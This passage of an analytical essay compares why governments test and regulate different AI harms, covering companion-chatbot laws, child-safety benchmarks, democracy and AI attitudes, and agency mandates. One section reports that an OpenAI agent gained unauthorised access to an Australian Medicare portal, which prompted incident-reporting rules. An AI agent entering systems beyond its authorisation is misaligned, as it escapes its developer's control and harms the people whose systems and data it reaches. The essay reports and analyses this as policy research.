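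The EU's AI Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, and from August 2026 it also requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. The European Parliament went further in November 2025, calling in a non-binding resolution for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent.

### Who tests for these harms?

Researchers in several countries have built tests for child safety and emotional reliance. In Singapore, Khoo, Chua and Shong of the government's technology agency published *MinorBench* in 2025, after studying how pupils used and misused a school chatbot. It measures whether a model refuses unsuitable requests from children. A team at Zhejiang University in China published *SproutBench* the same year. Its 1,283 prompts are designed for three age groups, from early childhood to adolescence, and cover emotional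 dependence, privacy and the imitation of dangerous behaviour. The team tested 47 models with it.

*INTIMA* (2025), by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, tests models with 368 prompts that resemble things people say to AI companions. The researchers classified each answer as encouraging companionship, keeping a boundary or neutral. If a user wrote that only the chatbot understood them, an answer that welcomed this bond would count as encouraging companionship, while one that reminded the user it was software would count as keeping a boundary. All four models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they kept boundaries.

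OpenAI published a more favourable result for its own model in October 2025. It used more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, and had software grade the replies. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of the conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose the conversations and decided what counted as a good answer, and it has since replaced the model.

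These tests don't follow the framings in national laws. A team at a company with American and French roots built the test most focused on attachment, while Singapore's test checks whether models refuse unsuitable requests. All of them measure what a model writes, but dependence develops in a person over weeks or months. A reassuring reply could comfort one user and deepen another's isolation, so testers would also have to follow users over time to find out whether a better score means less dependence.

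### Does culture predict the framing?

| Rule or case | Main framing | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Dependence, damaged relationships and political order | Everyone, especially minors and older people | In force |
| New York's companion law | Suicide risk and mistaking AI for a person | Everyone | In force |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide risk, mistaking AI for a person, and sexual content | Everyone, especially minors | In force |
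| Oregon's and Washington's laws | Suicide, sexual exploitation and manipulation | Everyone, especially minors | In force from January 2027 |
| Eight states' lawsuits | Consumer deception | Children and adults | Pending |
| Australia's codes | Harmful content | Minors | In force |
| Italy's AI law | Lack of parental consent | Children under 14 | In force |

Nearly all these governments have acted to protect children, so there is little variation in the choice of harm for culture to explain. They differ more in how they frame the harm, and at first these differences seem to fit the theory's distinction between individualists and hierarchists. Xin argues that the American laws treat people as rational individuals who can decide for themselves once they know they are talking to a machine, and so intervene mainly in extreme cases. The Chinese state, according to Xin, treats users as members of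 families and a wider society, and expects AI to support those relationships.

The theory expects related fears to occur together, and China's treatment of other technologies offers some further support for this. Singer and Sheehan note that China already limits how long minors can play video games and forbids them to use phones at school. But Australia, which commentators usually call individualist, has banned children under 16 from having social media accounts, so concern about young people's screen habits is not limited to hierarchist cultures.

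Xin compared the American laws with China's draft, but the final version, issued less than four months later, left out some of the clauses that best fitted the cultural explanation. The CAC dropped the requirement for training data to reflect traditional Chinese culture but kept the one for core socialist values. It also dropped the ban on imitating older users' relatives and the right of guardians to have children's chat records deleted.

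California's law changed during drafting too. State senator Steve Padilla's original bill would have stopped chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines also use. Xin reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause. American court decisions that protect computer code and platforms' choices as speech make such rules harder to defend. Padilla had described the harm much as Chinese officials did, although a defender of cultural theory could call the foundation's objection individualist. Oregon and Washington have since passed rules against similar techniques.

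The legal tools available to officials explain some framings more simply than culture does. Attorneys general can sue under consumer-protection law without waiting for a new statute, and they had recently sued social media companies. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Italy's regulator treated Replika as a data protection problem because its job was to enforce data protection law.

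Even one government can frame the same rules differently. When China issued its measures in April, the state news agency, Xinhua, emphasised children in *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). When the measures took effect in July, Xinhua presented them as a way to curb emotional dependence on AI companions. Someone classifying countries by their framing could label China differently depending on which report they read.

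China differs most clearly from the other places compared here in protecting adults from dependence, so this is the best evidence for a cultural framing. But China limits video game time only for minors. If a lasting national culture made officials treat adults' dependence on technology as the state's business, we might have expected them to limit adults' gaming time too, years ago.

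## What explains the differences better than culture?

Countries differ in how they choose their rulers, which agency runs their AI tests, whether they build advanced models, what has gone wrong there and whose rules they copy. Any of these could lead governments to test for different harms, and several may act at once. To separate their effects from culture's, we need cases where culture and these factors would lead to different tests.

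### Political regime

A government that voters can't remove has to stop its opponents from organising, so it has good reason to test chatbots for speech that threatens its authority. An elected government may dislike criticism just as much, but courts, rival parties and the press make it hard to ban. This explanation predicts tests for subversion in China but not in Japan, although commentators call both countries hierarchist. The prediction has held so far. China's 31 risks include subversion and harm to the national image, while the ten perspectives in the guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute include nothing similar.

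A country's regime may also affect how its public sees AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares 47 countries using a survey of 48,340 adults for the accounting firm KPMG and the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI, considered it less trustworthy and were less willing to rely on it. Democracy scores alone accounted for between 47% and 60% of the variation in the national averages on these measures. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people under secretive governments are used to unexplained decisions, so they mind less when software makes them.

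More democratic countries may also be more individualist, so the researchers added a measure of individualism, available for 42 of the countries. The table shows how many standard deviations each attitude changes when democracy or individualism rises by one standard deviation.

| | Acceptance of AI | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy alone (47 countries) | −0.70 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
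| Democracy, with individualism in the model | −0.57 | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Individualism, in the same model | −0.42 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| Democracy, with all controls | −0.35 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Individualism, with all controls | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

The other controls were age, gender, education, national income and how much people knew about AI. With all of them included, democracy was still associated with lower acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, but its association with trust could have been due to chance. Individualism therefore doesn't account for the whole pattern. But before the researchers added the other controls, individualism was related to perceived trustworthiness and trust at least as closely as democracy was, so the results don't clearly show that regime explains the differences better than culture. The full model has twelve predictors for only 42 countries, which makes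 its estimates fragile.

The pattern remained when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so it does not depend on a few extreme cases. It also remained when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so AI weakening democracies since then can't be the whole explanation. Democracy may also explain part of the enthusiasm for AI that pollsters find in emerging economies. Accounting for democracy scores reduced the difference between emerging and advanced economies by roughly 30 to 45%, depending on the attitude and on which countries counted as emerging.

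The remaining correlation is between countries, and it may still be partly cultural. Political culture is one of the five components of the Democracy Index, so the measure of regime includes some culture. Individualism is only one cultural dimension, and the study doesn't measure hierarchy. People in authoritarian countries may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an online survey. All three outcomes are overall attitudes, so the study can't show which harms people fear.

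Regime type also does little to explain the differences among democracies. Britain, India and South Korea all elect their governments, yet Britain's institute has tested models for self-replication, India's has paid for work on gender bias, and South Korea's has mainly tested models in Korean.

### The agency's mandate

Agencies usually test for problems they already have the staff, legal powers and budget to handle. If this explains the choice of tests, two agencies in one country should look for different failures, and similar agencies in different countries should look for similar ones.

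China provides some evidence that something other than culture explains the differences. The CAC, an internet regulator, has companies test what chatbots say, while the Ministry of Public Security was more concerned about weak control over the use of data and outputs. Both agencies serve the same party in the same country, so neither the regime nor national culture explains why they emphasised different failures.

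Mandates can also change quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two changes to the British institute's mandate in its first 15 months.

But the British institute, a security body, still studied emotional dependence. An American standards agency had no obvious reason to score Chinese models on Communist Party talking points until President Trump ordered evaluations of those models. Politicians can add tests that an agency would not have chosen.

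The choice of agency also needs explaining. If China's leaders gave the job to an internet regulator because they already cared most about online speech, the mandate passed on their priorities but didn't create them.

### Civic epistemology

National tradition may influence which agency a government chooses and what the public expects from it. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, uses the term "civic epistemology" for a public's culturally specific expectations about how the state should produce, test and use expert knowledge. In a talk summarised in the STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, she argued that a state can't rely on science unless its citizens can recognise the state's demonstrations of what it knows.

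Jasanoff introduced the idea in *Designs on Nature* (2005), a comparison of how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology. Americans expected experts to defend their figures against opponents, often in court. The British put more trust in individuals with a record of public service, while Germans put more trust in committees that represented all the relevant interests.

For AI, the idea is better at predicting how a country will test for a harm than which harm it will choose. Suppose Americans and Britons are equally afraid that chatbots will encourage teenagers to hurt themselves. American officials might sue a company and make it defend its design in court, while British officials might ask a small group of respected specialists to test the models and publish a report. American attorneys general have in fact sued OpenAI, and Britain has relied heavily on its technical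 institute.

It is more believable that a country's citizens share similar expectations about what counts as proof than that they share the same fears, and such expectations could outlast a change of government. However, the United States also set up a technical institute much like Britain's, and the two institutes have tested a model together. A lasting American tradition of public argument also can't explain why Biden's officials looked for discrimination and Trump's looked for "woke" AI.

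### Who builds the models?

A government whose companies build the most advanced models can more easily question the engineers and test models before release. A country that imports finished models has less access, and its first concern may be whether they work in its languages and treat its people fairly. We would therefore expect the United States, China and Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, to test for extreme abilities, and importers to test for language gaps and bias.

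Several programmes fit this explanation, such as Singapore's tests in many languages and India's work on gender bias. The growing interest of China's leaders in the safety of advanced models also fits. The analyst Xiaomeng Lu linked that interest to the progress of Chinese models.

Others don't fit this explanation. China builds some of the world's best models, but its compulsory tests are about content. The EU builds few of them but has sought outside help to test for mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. Australia relies on foreign companies for its most advanced models, yet its government now wants third parties to evaluate them, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. An importer with a large enough market can require companies to provide access to their models for testing as a condition of doing business there. Open-weight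 models weaken the explanation further, because anyone with enough computing power can download and test them.

Industry may also influence governments through investment. A country that wants AI companies to build data centres has a reason to avoid rules that might drive them away. Australia seemed to act on this reason in December 2025. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported that its centre-left Labor government had published a plan to attract data centre investment and abandoned earlier proposals for tougher rules. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* adds that the government had been considering mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses but decided to rely on existing laws instead.

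Eleven months later, the same government announced a new AI regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic still had plans for very large data centres in Australia, so the country's position in the industry had hardly changed. But in the meantime, one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government website.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an online portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it discovered this only in August, and it told the government in September. Australian ministers therefore didn't know about the breach when they made two announcements about AI in July, so the announcements show their priorities shortly before the incident could have affected them.

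One July announcement was a national framework on copyright, education, the workforce and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). In the other, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the Australian Government promised to make AI work better for Australians, including young people. The priorities included privacy reform, safety at work and a legal duty on AI companies to prevent harm, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*.

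| Date | What the Australian government announced |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A plan to attract investment and rely on existing laws |
| July 2026 | A framework for copyright, education, work and energy; consumer priorities such as privacy and a duty of care |
| September 2026 | News of the breach, and an urgent review |
| November 2026 | A regulator, independent tests of advanced models, security controls and compulsory reporting of incidents |

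The November plan comes much closer to addressing loss of control. Companies would have to tell the government quickly about incidents such as "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Some recommend only that the government consider an idea, such as a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

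None of this is law yet, and the government has not set the penalties. The breach is the most obvious thing that changed between July and November. The country had the same prime minister, political system and public values throughout, and the AI Safety Institute that would test the models already existed inside the industry department.

The incident was also mild. OpenAI said that no private information was compromised, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. Officials were apparently reacting to what the breach implied. An agent had entered a government system without OpenAI intending it to, and the government learned of this three months later. A similar failure in a hospital or a power grid could be much worse.

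The breach was not the only cause. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government was already calling for tighter regulation and preparing AI laws that would start in 2027. Australian companies already had to disclose cyber intrusions within 72 hours, so compulsory reporting was familiar. In October, several government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. The breach may have changed the subject of the new rules and brought them forward, but the government may have wanted rules anyway.

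Australia's July priorities may also still stand. Ministers added rogue agents to their list of dangers, but nothing they announced in November shows that they now consider this danger more important than children's safety or privacy.

Cultural theorists could point out that people still had to decide whom to blame. Cybersecurity minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which puts the responsibility on the developer. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles praised the country's cyber defences. The government could have blamed the weak security of its own website instead. Douglas's account of blame fits this choice, but almost any government would rather blame a foreign company than itself, whatever its culture.

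Incidents also can't explain tests that began before them, as Britain's tests for loss of control did.

### Copying

Officials who have to regulate a new technology quickly can save time by copying other countries. If they do, countries with different cultures should end up with similar lists of failures to test, and the lists should be more alike where officials or researchers are in contact. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes AI safety institutes as perhaps the first model of AI governance that several governments adopted in a similar form.

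Similarity alone doesn't prove copying. Britain and Japan might both worry about terrorists using AI because terrorism is dangerous in both countries. Shared details that could easily have been different are stronger evidence. California's SB 53 and Biden's order both use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, though no danger begins at exactly that number. Some Chinese researchers also use the same 31 categories as the official list.

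The Australian plan may be partly copied too. According to White, it would require companies to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents, much as the American state laws on advanced models do. If so, the breach would explain when Australia acted, and foreign laws would help explain what it chose to do.

Copying is also a problem for statistical studies of culture. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who objected that societies may share a custom because one learned it from another. If ten hierarchist countries tested chatbots for rumours, they would provide ten pieces of evidence for cultural theory only if each had decided independently. If nine had copied the tenth, there would be closer to one piece of evidence.

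Culture still plays some part, because officials choose whom to copy and may prefer countries they consider similar to their own. They may also copy an institution without copying its priorities. By the end of 2024, Britain, Japan and South Korea each had an AI Safety Institute, but the three went on to publish very different work. Countries can also stop cooperating. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the international network's role in coordinating tests as increasingly nominal, because the United States withdrew from joint testing.

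### Which causes change quickly enough?

Culture usually changes slowly, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden change. Suppose that 2% of a country's adults die each year and the same number of young people reach adulthood. If 60% of the new adults are egalitarian, compared with 40% of those who died, the egalitarian share of adults would rise by only 0.4 percentage points a year. Even a generational difference this large would hardly have changed Australian values between December 2025 and November 2026.

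The table compares how well each explanation fits two sudden changes, the Australian one and the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025.

| Explanation | How quickly it usually changes | United States, January 2025 | Australia, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National culture | Over decades | Poor | Poor |
| Political regime | Rarely | Poor | Poor |
| Agency's mandate | Within months | Partial, since a president can rewrite it | Poor, since the new mandate came afterwards |
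| Industry position | Over years | Poor | Poor |
| Incidents | Within days | Poor, with no obvious trigger | Good |
| Copying | Within months | Poor | Partial |

National culture explains both cases poorly, but none of the other explanations accounts well for the American change either. The agencies' instructions changed because voters had elected a different president. This gives cultural theorists a good reply, because they have always held that people with rival worldviews compete in every country. An election can put people with a different worldview in charge in a single day, even if no citizen's values have changed.

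Some evidence from the United States supports this. Swedlow and colleagues found different mixtures of worldviews among Democrats and Republicans, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that Americans' values helped predict their opinions of AI. The Trump administration also changed its position on several dangers at once, including misinformation and climate change, as the theory would predict.

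Britain fits the reply less well, because the Labour government elected in July 2024 moved the institute away from work on bias. The government may have had other reasons, such as wanting to concentrate on national security, but these aren't differences in worldview between the parties.

Australia is even harder for the theory to explain, because the same party, Labor, was in power throughout. A defender could argue that the breach contradicted what ministers believed about AI and pushed them towards another worldview, as Swedlow allows. If so, their attitudes to other risks should have changed too. But before it knew about the breach, the government had banned children under 16 from social media and planned to restrict data centres. Labor was evidently already willing to regulate technology companies, so new information about AI is a simpler explanation than a new worldview.

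If elections decide which worldview governs, we need to know which party is in power to predict what a country will test for. That undermines the idea of a stable national risk culture. The theory's link between worldviews and parties would also need to hold in other countries. In the World Values Survey analysis, people's broad value profiles barely predicted whether they thought AI was good or bad.

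Speed is less useful for explaining differences that last. China's government controlled political speech online long before it had chatbots to test, and China's one-party system and many of its traditions are older than the internet. The timing of its tests for subversion therefore can't show whether regime or culture is the better explanation.
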